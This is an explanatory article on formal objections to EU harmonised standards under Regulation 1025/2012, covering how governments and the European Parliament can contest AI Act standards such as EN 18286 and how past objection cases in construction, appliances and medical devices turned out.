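# Formal objections to EU harmonised standards and the AI Act

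## Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity under the AI Act

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards organisation adopts at the European Commission's request to help companies apply EU law. The three European standards organisations are CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation), CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) and ETSI (which covers telecommunications). All three are private bodies, but a company that follows one of their harmonised standards can gain a legal advantage. This raises the question of who can contest a privately written standard once the law relies on it.

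Article 11 of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, currently allows a Member State or the European Parliament to raise a formal objection, which is a reasoned notice that a harmonised standard does not entirely satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. These objections matter more now because the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, leaves much of the technical detail of its rules on high-risk AI systems to harmonised standards. High-risk systems are, roughly, those that act as safety components in regulated products and those that organisations use in sensitive fields such as hiring, credit or policing.

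The AI Act follows the New Approach to product law, which the EU adopted in 1985. Under this approach, legislation sets only "essential requirements", the results that a product must achieve, and standards bodies supply the technical detail. Article 15, for instance, requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but gives no error rate and no test. Engineers and other experts are supposed to provide those details in a standard. For a pressure vessel or a lift, this is mostly an engineering task. But the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so the people who write its standards have to turn rights into things that an assessor can check.

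### What the presumption gives

Under the European Union's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the law presumes that a high-risk AI system conforming to all or part of a harmonised standard meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. This presumption of conformity is the legal advantage of following a standard. However good a standard is, it gives this advantage only after the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the European Union, a step known as citation.

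The presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". A provider (the AI Act's word for whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market) that follows a cited standard on logging has no presumption about human oversight. If the standard covers only part of what the law requires on logging, the provider must prove compliance with the rest in some other way. The provider still has the underlying duty, but the burden of proof shifts, so anyone who doubts that the system complies has to show where it falls short.

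Providers do not have to use harmonised standards. A company may build its system differently and show that it meets the Act, but this is usually harder. The company must decide what "appropriate" accuracy means for its product, devise a way to measure it, and then persuade an assessor or a national authority that it got both right, without knowing beforehand whether they will agree. A small firm is unlikely to choose this route if a cited standard is available. In the German law journal ZEuS, Tretow (2026) describes the result as a de facto force ("faktische Geltungskraft") that privately written standards acquire only through publication in the Official Journal.

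### From request to citation

EN 18286, on quality management systems, is the first AI Act standard to complete the process. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products.

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a decision in which the Commission asks the standards bodies to write standards and specifies what they must cover. The Commission issued its first AI request in May 2023, before the AI Act was law, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) then replaced the first request, partly to set a new deadline and partly to match the final text of the Act.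 The new deadline was 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after the decision, and CEN and CENELEC missed it as well.

The 2025 request has ten items: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. CEN and CENELEC must state in each harmonised standard which legal requirements it covers and to what extent, because this determines how far the presumption of conformity applies. Where applicable, the standards must also contain test methods and objectively verifiable criteria. The Commission allowed the drafters to build on international standards only if these are compatible with the AI Act's purpose and approach.

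A committee of Member State representatives gives an opinion on the request before the Commission adopts it. In one recital of the request, the Commission urges public authorities to take part at every stage of the drafting, partly "to avoid ex-post objections to and modifications of harmonised standards". The Commission therefore had the possibility of formal objections in mind before any AI standard was ready, and it evidently hoped that governments would settle their differences during the drafting.

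CEN and CENELEC accepted the work and gave it to JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that they had set up in June 2021. Its experts join through national standards bodies, and their affiliations are disputed. European Commission officials attend but do not write the standards. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that seven of its officials were registered in JTC 21 as observers without voting rights, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the application of the Act. They explain the law to the experts and point out problems early. The Commission considers the technical content the responsibility of the standards bodies and says it has no power to interfere as long as the standard is consistent with the law.

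When JTC 21 has a full draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which the national standards bodies collect comments from any stakeholder who wishes to send them. The draft of EN 18286 reached this stage in October 2025. After the enquiry, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote. In many countries these bodies are private associations, as Germany's DIN is, so a government may well disagree with a standard that its country's body has approved.

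According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft AI standard that does well in the enquiry can skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version. The two organisations described this as exceptional and temporary. A standard could still reach the Commission, and perhaps the Official Journal, before its drafters have answered criticisms they have already received. EN 18286 seems to have gone through the formal vote, because its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026.

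### The Commission's assessment

Under Article 10(5) of the 2012 regulation, the Commission assesses whether a finished standard complies with the request. Article 10(6) provides for citation only if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover. In other fields the Commission has often relied on outside consultants for this assessment, but for the AI Act it chose to use its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service.

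The consultants work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under it, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and it should not reinterpret the law. Its requirements should also concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This last criterion makes sense for a toy or a machine but is harder to apply to EN 18286, which is entirely about how a company organises itself.

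The Commission held a trial run of the assessment in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards against the checklist. It told the Ombudsman that they found "a number of issues", mainly with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission did not say which drafts had which faults, so their seriousness is hard to judge. But these are problems of substance. If a requirement is too general, two companies can both claim to meet it while doing quite different things, and if two standards fit together badly, they can leave a legal requirement uncovered. The exercise supports the Commission's claim that it monitors the work closely, though the account is the Commission's own.

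The Commission has also rejected an existing standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as unsuitable for Article 17. Using this international standard for AI management systems, published in 2023, would have been the obvious shortcut, but the Commission found that it differs fundamentally from the AI Act in what it means by "risk" and in the purpose of its management system. Management standards from ISO, the international standards organisation, define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the AI Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage the first kind of risk well and neglect the second. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives this mismatch as the reason for requesting a new standard, which became EN 18286.

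CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the Commission cited the standard through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. The standard applies to providers in every sector, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as one of a set of related standards.

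For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the AI Act attaches the presumption of conformity to Section 2 of the chapter on those systems (Articles 8 to 15). The duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. A later passage of Article 40, as amended in 2026, does refer to standards that facilitate a presumption for both sections, and the Commission plainly considered EN 18286, the first cited AI standard, fit for citation. But a lawyer could still argue about how much protection the standard gives companies that follow it.

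### The legal status of a cited standard

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over stone aggregate for a building, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court can therefore interpret the standard. It relied on the Commission's control over the standardisation process, including the Commission's duty to check the final draft before publication. The Commission tightened its procedures in response. It also moved citations from the Official Journal's C series, for information and notices, to the L series, for legislation.

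In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of cited standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The Court held that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law, because people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

The Commission reads the second judgment narrowly. It told the Ombudsman that a standard has no legal effects before citation, and that the right of access the Court recognised therefore does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. This follows the Court's logic fairly closely, but it means that outsiders can demand access to the text only when the presumption of conformity already applies. Before that they depend on the public enquiry, and they have no comparable way to learn why the drafters chose one solution over another. Neither judgment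 created a procedure for citizens or companies to have a standard corrected.

### The position in December 2026

EN 18286 was the only AI Act standard with a citation when the parliamentary research service last updated its timeline, the European Parliament's *AI Act*, on 21 October 2026. The others were still in development. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026) both date from May 2026. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably need to extend or replace it again.

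These delays have already changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act on 8 July 2026. Its second recital lists the late preparation of standards among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than legislators had expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems in the sensitive fields listed in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026 but now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI embedded in regulated products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028.

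The first of these dates is a year away. By then, JTC 21 has to finish most of the standards, the national bodies have to approve them and the Commission has to assess them. If suitable standards are still missing, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, though it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage. Everyone will be under pressure to accept the standards that are available. That pressure makes it more likely that a standard with known weaknesses will be cited, and more costly for companies if a government then gets the citation withdrawn.

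Article 40 also provides for a presumption of conformity for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. It refers companies to a code of practice, which, as the European Parliament notes, cannot give a presumption of conformity. Member States therefore have no harmonised standard for these models to object to under Article 11.

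On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation that would repeal the 2012 regulation on standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four. Unless the Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal, the 2012 regulation continues to govern citation and any formal objection to EN 18286.

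## What Article 11 allows and how it differs from other checks

The current rules on formal objections are in Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), in the version that has applied since 13 December 2024. A 2023 law on general product safety extended the article to standards written in support of that law. For harmonised standards, it kept the substance of the original wording, *Formal objections to harmonised standards*.

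Article 11 does not apply where another EU law has its own procedure for objecting to harmonised standards. The AI Act has no such procedure, so Article 11 applies to EN 18286 and to any standards JTC 21 finishes later.

### Who may object, and on what ground

Only a Member State or the European Parliament may object. "Member State" means the government, not the national standards body that voted on the text. Article 3 of the same regulation forbids national standards bodies to do anything that could prejudice the harmonisation, and requires them to withdraw conflicting national standards once a new harmonised standard is published. If Germany's DIN lost a vote on an AI standard, it would have to withdraw any conflicting standard of its own, but the German government could still object.

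The only ground for an objection is that a standard "does not entirely satisfy the requirements which it aims to cover", meaning requirements set out in EU legislation. Because of the word "entirely", an objector only has to show that the standard falls short somewhere, not that it is useless or dangerous. But the shortfall has to concern a requirement that the standard aims to cover. Suppose a standard on datasets claimed to cover the AI Act's duty to examine training data for bias, but required providers to look only for differences between men and women. A government could object, because the Act covers every kind of discrimination that EU law prohibits. If the standard did not claim to cover bias, the government could not object on that point.

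To object to a standard under Article 11, a government has to show that the text fails to meet a legal requirement. It cannot object just because it thinks that large companies dominated the drafting, that the committee ignored good comments, or that small firms cannot afford to comply.

The objector must give the Commission "a detailed explanation". The regulation does not specify how detailed it must be, or require test results, evidence of an accident or any particular form. In practice, an objector presumably has to identify the clause at fault and the legal requirement it fails, because the Commission has to decide whether the clause meets that requirement.

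Governments cannot formally object to a draft, because Article 2 defines a harmonised standard as one that a European standards organisation has adopted. Before adoption, a government has to work through its national standards body or the public enquiry. After adoption, it can object before or after the standard is cited. For EN 18286, about three months passed between adoption in July 2026 and citation in October.

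### What the Commission can decide

Before it decides, the Commission must consult the committee set up by the law that the standard supports. The AI Act provides for such a committee, made up of Member State representatives. If a law has no committee, the Commission consults experts in the field in some other way.

Article 12 also requires the Commission to inform all stakeholders through a notification system before deciding on an objection. The Commission's *Notification system* is a web page with a feed that anyone can follow, and the Commission also publishes its decisions there. A consumer organisation can therefore learn that a government has objected and send in its own view, but Article 12 does not oblige the Commission to reply.

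The decisions open to the Commission depend on whether it has already cited the standard.

| | Before citation | After citation |
|---|---|---|
| Possible decisions | Publish, publish with restriction, or not publish | Maintain, maintain with restriction, or withdraw |
| Committee procedure | Advisory | Examination |
| Effect of a vote against the Commission's draft | The Commission must take the utmost account of it but may go ahead | A qualified majority against the draft blocks it |

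A restriction lets the Commission deal with one bad clause without giving up the whole standard. In the dataset example, it could keep the citation but state that the clause on bias gives no presumption of conformity. Providers could still rely on the rest of the standard.

Withdrawing a standard's citation does not withdraw the standard itself. The Commission must tell the standards organisation its decision and may ask for a revision, but it cannot revise the text itself. Under Article 10, as amended in 2022, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard that the Commission has requested. A company could therefore keep buying and following an AI standard after the Commission had withdrawn the citation, but doing so would not give it a presumption of conformity.

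### What a vote can block

One objection can involve two committees. The Commission consults the AI Act's committee on the substance, but under Article 11 the draft decision goes through the procedures in Article 22, which sets up a separate committee for standardisation in general. Regulation (EU) No 182/2011, the general EU law on such committees, sets the voting rules.

In the advisory procedure, the committee decides by simple majority if it votes, and the Commission may depart from the result. The Commission could therefore cite an AI standard for the first time even if most governments sided with the objector.

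The examination procedure gives governments more power. A negative opinion needs a qualified majority, which is 55% of the Member States representing 65% of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission may usually adopt its draft. But if a simple majority opposes the draft, or the decision concerns the protection of human health or safety, the Commission must first amend the draft or take it to an appeal committee. There too, only a qualified majority against the draft is certain to stop it. A dispute about AI in a medical device would probably count as a matter of health or safety, but it is much less clear whether a dispute about software that ranks job applicants would.

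Governments can vote only on the Commission's draft. If the Commission agrees with the objector and proposes to withdraw a citation, a qualified majority can block the withdrawal. If the Commission rejects the objection and proposes to maintain the citation, a qualified majority can block that decision too, but the citation stays in the Official Journal until the Commission adopts a decision to remove it. A large majority of governments could put strong pressure on the Commission and might get an amended draft with a restriction, but they could not withdraw the citation themselves.

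Parliament has no seat on either committee, so when it objects, it depends on the Commission and on governments that may not share its view. A government that objects can argue its case in committee and vote. Under the general committee rules, Parliament may tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft, though this procedure does not address the quality of the standard.

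### What the text does not provide

Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, although other parts of the European Union's 2012 regulation do set time limits. A standards organisation has one month to say whether it accepts a standardisation request, and three months to reply to the Commission's comments on a draft. Objectors have no deadline either, so a government may object years after a standard is cited, for instance when experience has shown that a test misses something important.

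If the Commission has already cited a standard, the presumption of conformity continues while the Commission considers an objection, and providers may keep using the standard for new systems. Article 11 does not expressly stop the Commission from citing a standard while an objection is pending, although the power to decide "not to publish" would make little sense if the Commission routinely did so. The article has no transitional rule for companies that relied in good faith on a standard whose citation the Commission later withdraws.

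Only a member state government or the European Parliament can formally object. A company that finds a standard unworkable, or a person whom a compliant AI system has treated unfairly, has to persuade one of them to take up the matter, and Article 11 does not oblige either to respond. CEN and CENELEC cannot formally object to their own standard if they discover a mistake, though they can revise it.

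### The rule before 2012

Many product laws once had their own objection clauses. Article 14 of the 2009 Toy Safety Directive, *Formal objection to a harmonised standard*, is typical because it follows a model clause that EU legislators drew up a year earlier. It allowed a Member State or the Commission to object, but not the Parliament.

Under the earlier directive, an objecting government took the matter directly to a standing committee on standards and gave its arguments. The committee consulted the European standards bodies and had to deliver its opinion without delay. The Commission then decided in light of that opinion, choosing from the same six possible decisions as today. The ground for objecting was also nearly the same, but the directive referred to the requirements a standard "covers", while the 2012 regulation refers to those it "aims to cover".

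The 2012 regulation gave Parliament the right to object and gave governments a vote that can block a decision on a cited standard. But a government now sends its objection to the Commission, which then consults the committee, and the committee is no longer instructed to give its opinion without delay. Article 11 also no longer names the Commission as a possible objector, so it gives the Commission no express way to start the procedure on its own initiative. Naming the Commission may have seemed unnecessary because it checks every standard before citation and decides every objection afterwards.

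The regulation deleted the objection clauses in several older directives, including those on lifts and pressure equipment, and made references to those clauses count as references to Article 11. It did not amend the Toy Safety Directive, so toys kept their own procedure at first.

### The Commission's assessment and the safeguard procedure

Before citing a standard, the Commission considers much the same question as it would in a formal objection. This assessment does not depend on a complaint, and under Article 10(5) the Commission carries it out "together with the European standardisation organisations". A formal objection comes from someone outside that relationship. If it comes after citation, the objector is asking the Commission to change a conclusion it has already reached and published.

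The AI Act's safeguard procedure starts with a particular AI system. Suppose a French market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on the market, orders a provider to withdraw a system. If another country's authority objects, or the Commission considers the order contrary to EU law, the Commission consults the French authority and the company and then evaluates the order. According to the European Commission's *Article 81*, all Member States must take appropriate restrictive action if the order is justified, and France must withdraw the order if it is not. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission has six months to decide, or 60 days if the case concerns a prohibited AI practice.

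If the Commission finds the national measure justified and attributes the system's non-compliance to shortcomings in a harmonised standard, it "shall apply the procedure provided for in Article 11", according to the text of Article 81(3) on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This is a second way to start the Article 11 procedure for AI standards, and the Commission must use it even if no government or Parliament has filed a formal objection.

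This second way, however, works only if a national authority finds a non-compliant system and acts against it, someone contests the measure, and the Commission traces the problem to the standard. It will also be of little use before December 2027, when authorities can start to enforce the Annex III rules against a provider that follows EN 18286. A government that finds a fault in that standard today can raise a formal objection without waiting for a non-compliant system.

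### Objections to common specifications

Common specifications are fallback rules set by the Commission itself, so there is no private standards body whose work a government could contest. Article 41 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows them only in certain situations, such as when the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline, or deliver standards that do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. A provider that follows a common specification gets a presumption of conformity, as it would from a cited standard. A provider that chooses another solution must "duly justify" that the solution is at least equivalent.

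Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 41* requires a Member State that considers a common specification not entirely in line with the Act's requirements to inform the Commission "with a detailed explanation", the same words as in Article 11. The paragraph does not mention the European Parliament. The Commission then assesses the information and amends the specification "if appropriate". The paragraph does not list possible decisions or require a separate vote on whether the objection is right, although Member State representatives would have to vote on any amendment.

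Parliament would therefore lose a right if the Commission replaced a missing harmonised standard with a common specification. This is odd because the Commission would then both write the rule and judge complaints about it.

Article 81(3) also refers shortcomings in common specifications to Article 11, but Article 11 covers publishing and withdrawing references to standards. A common specification is a Commission act and has no such reference, so the Commission would probably have to amend the act under Article 41, however it interpreted the cross-reference.

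Article 41 also covers general-purpose AI models, so a government could contest a common specification for them if the Commission adopted one. A government cannot use Article 11 against the code of practice for these models, because the code is not a harmonised standard. No European standards organisation adopted it in response to a standardisation request, and it has no citation that the Commission could restrict or withdraw.

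### Going to court

A formal objection is a request for the Commission to reassess a standard, while an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union challenges the legality of a Commission decision in the EU courts. Governments and the Parliament do not need to show any special interest to bring such an action against a decision to cite a standard. A company or an association normally has to show that the decision concerns it directly, and often individually too, which is difficult for anyone outside the dispute.

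The time limit for challenging a citation in court is two months, plus a few weeks when the period runs from publication. For the citation of EN 18286, it probably ends around the turn of the year. A government that discovers a weakness in the standard after that can still object under Article 11, and can sue over the Commission's answer if it disagrees. If the Commission never answers, the treaty also allows an action for failure to act, which partly makes up for the lack of a deadline for its answer.

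The EU courts can annul a citation if the Commission skipped a required step, gave inadequate reasons or misread the AI Act. On complex technical questions, they generally give the Commission considerable discretion, and they cannot add a restriction to the citation themselves. A national court can also refer a question about a cited standard to the Court of Justice, as an Irish court did in *James Elliott Construction*, but only if the answer matters to a case before it.

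### The proposal of October 2026

If the Parliament and the Council adopt the Commission's October proposal, the Article 11 procedure will end along with the rest of the 2012 regulation, unless the new law contains an equivalent. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), written for OpenForum Europe, which campaigns for open technology, lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the reasons for the revision.

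The available summaries do not mention formal objections, so they don't show whether the proposal would keep the procedure, add a deadline or change who may object. The changes they do describe could still affect objections indirectly. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines for requested standards and clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. It would also allow wider use of technical specifications from outside the European system, and "interim deliverables" to support conformity while the full standards are being prepared.

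These interim documents might fall outside Article 11, because it covers only European standards, which the 2012 regulation distinguishes from other specifications that a European standards organisation adopts. If an interim document or an external specification gave companies a legal advantage under the new law, governments and the Parliament would need an express right to contest it. More use of common specifications would also matter for AI, because Article 41 leaves the Parliament out.

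Another part of the proposal could make objections easier to prepare. EUbusiness reports that the Commission wants dedicated repositories with free access to standards developed under EU law. A civil society group could then read a cited standard without buying it, find the clause it considers deficient and take a precise complaint to a government. Industry has been concerned about the cost, and Orgalim, which represents European technology companies, had asked for a "financially viable" solution for access.

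If the new regulation replaces Article 11, it will also have to deal with the AI Act's reference to that article. The European Union solved the same problem in 2012 by providing that references to the deleted objection clauses would count as references to Article 11. A similar provision would preserve the link from the safeguard procedure.

The proposal is now before the Parliament and the Council, and interest groups are still trying to shape it. On 3 December 2026, three organisations representing small firms and builders published the *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (SBS, 2026). The paper welcomes the proposal's objectives but calls for stronger representation of small companies.

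## How formal objections have been used since 2013

Formal objections are rare. The European Commission's notification page lists 43 of them, from 18 June 2013 (inflatable protectors for motorcyclists) to 17 December 2025 (ride-on lawnmowers). The Commission had added no others by June 2026, and none of the 43 concerns AI. Orgalim's *From delay to delivery* (2025), an industry position paper, puts the number of harmonised standards at about 3,600. That is roughly one objection for every 84 standards over twelve and a half years.

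The Commission listed 13 formal objections in 2015 and eight in 2023, but none in 2019 or 2021. Almost all objections concern goods that can burn, crush, poison or otherwise physically injure someone.

| Product group | Notices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Construction products | 11 | Concrete slabs, manhole covers, room heaters |
| Household electrical appliances | 8 | Refrigerators, grills, whirlpool baths |
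| Machinery, power tools and vehicles | 7 | Quad bikes, electric bicycles, garden shredders |
| Protective equipment | 4 | Lifejackets, filtering masks |
| Toys | 3 | Mechanical safety, flammability |
| Gas appliances | 3 | Camping stoves, large outdoor boiling burners |
| Medical devices | 3 | Condoms, sterilisation residues |
| Mobile phones | 2 | Limits on exposure to electromagnetic fields |
| Meters and pressure equipment | 2 | Water meters, safety valves |

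Some objections came soon after the standard was published, such as the one in February 2016 to the 2015 edition of the condom standard. Others came much later. The standard for filtering masks dates from 2001 and was amended in 2009, but the objection to it dates from November 2023. Six standards or series appear on the list twice. For lifejackets and condoms, the second objection concerned a new edition, so revising a standard does not always prevent further objections. The general safety standard for household appliances appears in June 2023 and again that September, the second time expressly under the Machinery Directive. A standard can support several laws and may be adequate for one but deficient for another.

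### What the list leaves out

Each entry gives the standard, the date of the notice and, since July 2016, a deadline for feedback, normally four weeks. It does not give the objector, the alleged defect or the outcome. The heading describes all 43 objections as "pending", including the one from 2013. The European Commission keeps its decisions on objections in a separate list, so readers have to match the two lists to find out how a dispute ended.

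Sometimes the documents behind an entry identify the objector. The European Commission's *Formal objection against EN 71-2:2011-09 ‘Safety of toys’* (2020), for example, shows that Germany objected to the standard on the flammability of toys. The Commission published its draft decision together with the objection, while manufacturers and consumer groups could still comment.

The list does not show whether the European Parliament has ever objected, because some entries do not name the objector, though an objection from Parliament would probably have attracted some attention. Germany and Ireland brought the toy and construction cases described here.

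Parliament also had no right to object in many of these cases, because Article 28 of the EU's 2012 regulation leaves toys and construction products to the objection procedures in their own laws. Article 18 of the Construction Products Regulation of 2011, like the Toy Safety Directive, gives that right only to Member States and the Commission. Those two laws account for 14 of the 43 notices. The list therefore covers formal objections in general, and only part of it shows how Article 11 works.

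### Germany's construction cases

On 7 December 2015 the Commission listed ten objections to construction standards. Germany had raised at least four of them, against the standards for wood flooring (EN 14342), indoor sports floors (EN 14904) and two kinds of fuel tank (EN 13341 and EN 12285-2).

An October 2014 judgment helps explain this. The Court of Justice held that Germany had broken EU law by demanding extra national approval for construction products that harmonised standards already covered. One of those products was mineral wool insulation, whose standard is also among the ten on the 2015 list. Germany could no longer add its own requirements to a harmonised standard, so if it considered the standard too weak, it had to get the standard or its citation changed.

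Germany objected that the floor and tank standards were incomplete. It said the floor standards had no adequate way to assess the release of certain dangerous substances, such as volatile organic compounds, which evaporate from materials and pollute indoor air. It said the tank standards did not deal properly with tanks in places prone to earthquakes or floods.

In January 2017 the Commission maintained the citations of the two flooring standards with a restriction. In November 2017 it maintained the citations of the two tank standards without restriction. Germany challenged all four decisions. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, dismissed the actions in April and July 2019. The Court of Justice dismissed Germany's appeals in *Germany v Commission* in December 2020, five years after the notices.

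However, these judgments are an imperfect guide to Article 11. The test in Article 18 of the Construction Products Regulation is whether a standard satisfies the mandate (the older name for a standardisation request), not whether it satisfies the legislation. If the mandate leaves out a hazard, a standard can pass that test while doing little about the hazard.

### Two objections to the same aggregates standard

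EN 12620 covers aggregates, the sand, gravel and crushed stone that make up most of concrete. The European Commission's *Formal Objection against EN 12620:2002+A1:2008* (2015) was one of the ten notices of December 2015. The Commission listed a second objection to the same edition on 2 April 2025.

Ireland made the second objection. It considered the standard's test for total sulphur inadequate and relied on Article 18 of the Construction Products Regulation, according to *Notater fra møte i Standing Committee* (2025), meeting notes by Norway's building authority, Dibk. The EU's Standing Committee on Construction discussed the objection on 25 April, about three weeks after the notice.

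Sulphur matters because aggregate can contain sulphur minerals such as pyrite, which expand when they react with air and water and crack whatever is built with them. Pyrite and related minerals have damaged thousands of Irish houses. Pyrite was also central to *James Elliott Construction*, though that case concerned a different aggregates standard. If the test misses some of the sulphur, a quarry can follow the standard and still supply stone that damages buildings.

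The standard kept its legal effect after the first objection. *EN 12620:2002+A1:2008 Aggregates for concrete*, an entry in nlfnorm.cz, a Czech database of product rules, lists the standard as harmonised and gives references to it in the Official Journal from 2018 onwards, the latest in a consolidated text of February 2026. Ten years after the first objection, and ten months after the second notice, builders were still working with a text last amended in 2008. The 2015 objection may have concerned some other defect, so this does not show that the Commission ignored a known sulphur problem for a decade.

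### Refrigerators

The Low Voltage Directive, which covers most household electrical equipment, has no objection procedure of its own, so the objection to the refrigerator standard EN 60335-2-24 came under Article 11. The Commission listed the objection on 26 October 2016 and withdrew the citation of the 2010 edition through Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/2723. From these dates alone, the objection appears to have succeeded after seven years.

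The decision's recitals make that reading doubtful. In them, the European Commission first says that it asked for standards under the directive in 2012 and that the directive's safety objectives have not changed since. It then says that CEN and CENELEC revised harmonised standards on the basis of that request. The Commission usually introduces a routine replacement this way, when it cites a new edition of a standard and withdraws the old one after a transition period.

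*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1015* (2021) was an intermediate step. It covered standards for refrigerating appliances, ice-cream appliances and ice makers, and it also refers to work by CEN and CENELEC under the 2012 request. The objection may well have influenced the engineers' changes. But standards bodies revise appliance standards regularly anyway, so the withdrawal is not good evidence that the Commission upheld the objection.

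### The dispute over risk in medical devices

A case from before the 2012 regulation is closer to the problems of AI, because the disagreement was about how much risk the law allows. RAJ Devices reported in *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards* that the Commission itself had objected to 11 standards for medical devices and diagnostic tests, including EN ISO 14971, the standard on risk management. The Commission wanted either the standards to be changed or companies to stop referring to them in their technical documentation, the file that shows how a device meets the law.

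EN ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify the hazards of a device, estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, decide whether the risk is acceptable, reduce it if it is not, and monitor the device in use. These steps caused little trouble, but there was conflict over the decisions that the standard left to the manufacturer.

The international text allowed manufacturers to disregard negligible risks, while the EU directives required them to reduce all risks as far as possible. The text also discussed reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company weigh the cost of a safety measure, but the directives did not allow this. Finally, the text treated warnings to users as a way to control risk. Under the directives, a manufacturer had to tell users about any remaining risks but could not count the warning as a reduction.

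The standards bodies settled the matter in the 2012 European edition, which kept the international text and added annexes listing where that text fell short of the directives. A manufacturer could still follow the standard, but had to go further on the listed points to meet the law. The annexes worked much like a restriction on a citation, except that the limits were in the standard itself.

Manufacturers complained that "as far as possible" set no clear limit, since almost any device can be made a little safer at further expense. The EU's later regulations on medical devices partly addressed this complaint. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* requesting new standards under those regulations describes the duty as reducing risks as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. A manufacturer may therefore stop when a further safety measure would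 reduce the benefit to patients by more than it reduces their risk, but still may not stop because of expense alone. Article 9 of the AI Act raises a similar question of degree, because it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible".

The Commission could start this dispute because the medical device directives, like the Toy Safety Directive, allowed it to object. The directive on hazardous substances in electrical equipment also allows this, in Article 17, *Formal objection to a harmonised standard*.

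### The 2025 evaluation

In June 2025 the Commission's staff published an evaluation of the 2012 regulation, based partly on a study by Intellera Consulting, Fraunhofer ISI and Trinomics. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) says the system for formal objections "is considered to be too long, cumbersome and inefficient". This criticism is more credible because the Commission runs the procedure and had little reason to exaggerate its faults. But the summary gives no figures for how long objections take, how many succeed or what they cost.

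Its figures on standards in general help to explain why an objection can take so long to produce a better text. A harmonised standard takes six years on average, three of them for drafting and consensus-building. If the Commission withdraws a citation and asks for a revision, companies may wait years for a replacement. Orgalim mentions cases in which updating a harmonised standard to the latest international version took up to ten years, though it calls this evidence anecdotal. These delays give the Commission a reason to keep the citation of a flawed standard and add a restriction instead of withdrawing it.

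The evaluation also found that most cited standards are more than five years old. Products and knowledge about their hazards change in that time, which may be why so many objections concern old texts. The staff attribute some of the general slowness to the case law that began with *James Elliott Construction*. After the Court held that cited standards are part of EU law, the Commission added checks and formal decisions, which it describes as necessary but burdensome.

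### What industry wants

Orgalim wants the Commission to keep formal objections but to restrict or withdraw a citation only as a last resort, when a standard evidently fails to meet the requirements it covers. It also argues that governments should not use objections as "a shortcut to participation in the standardisation process".

It proposes that the objector, the standards bodies and technical experts in the field discuss the details before the wider expert groups take up the case. It also proposes that market surveillance authorities join the standards committees and present their concerns there before anyone files an objection. These authorities test products and investigate accidents, so they are often the first to know where a standard falls short.

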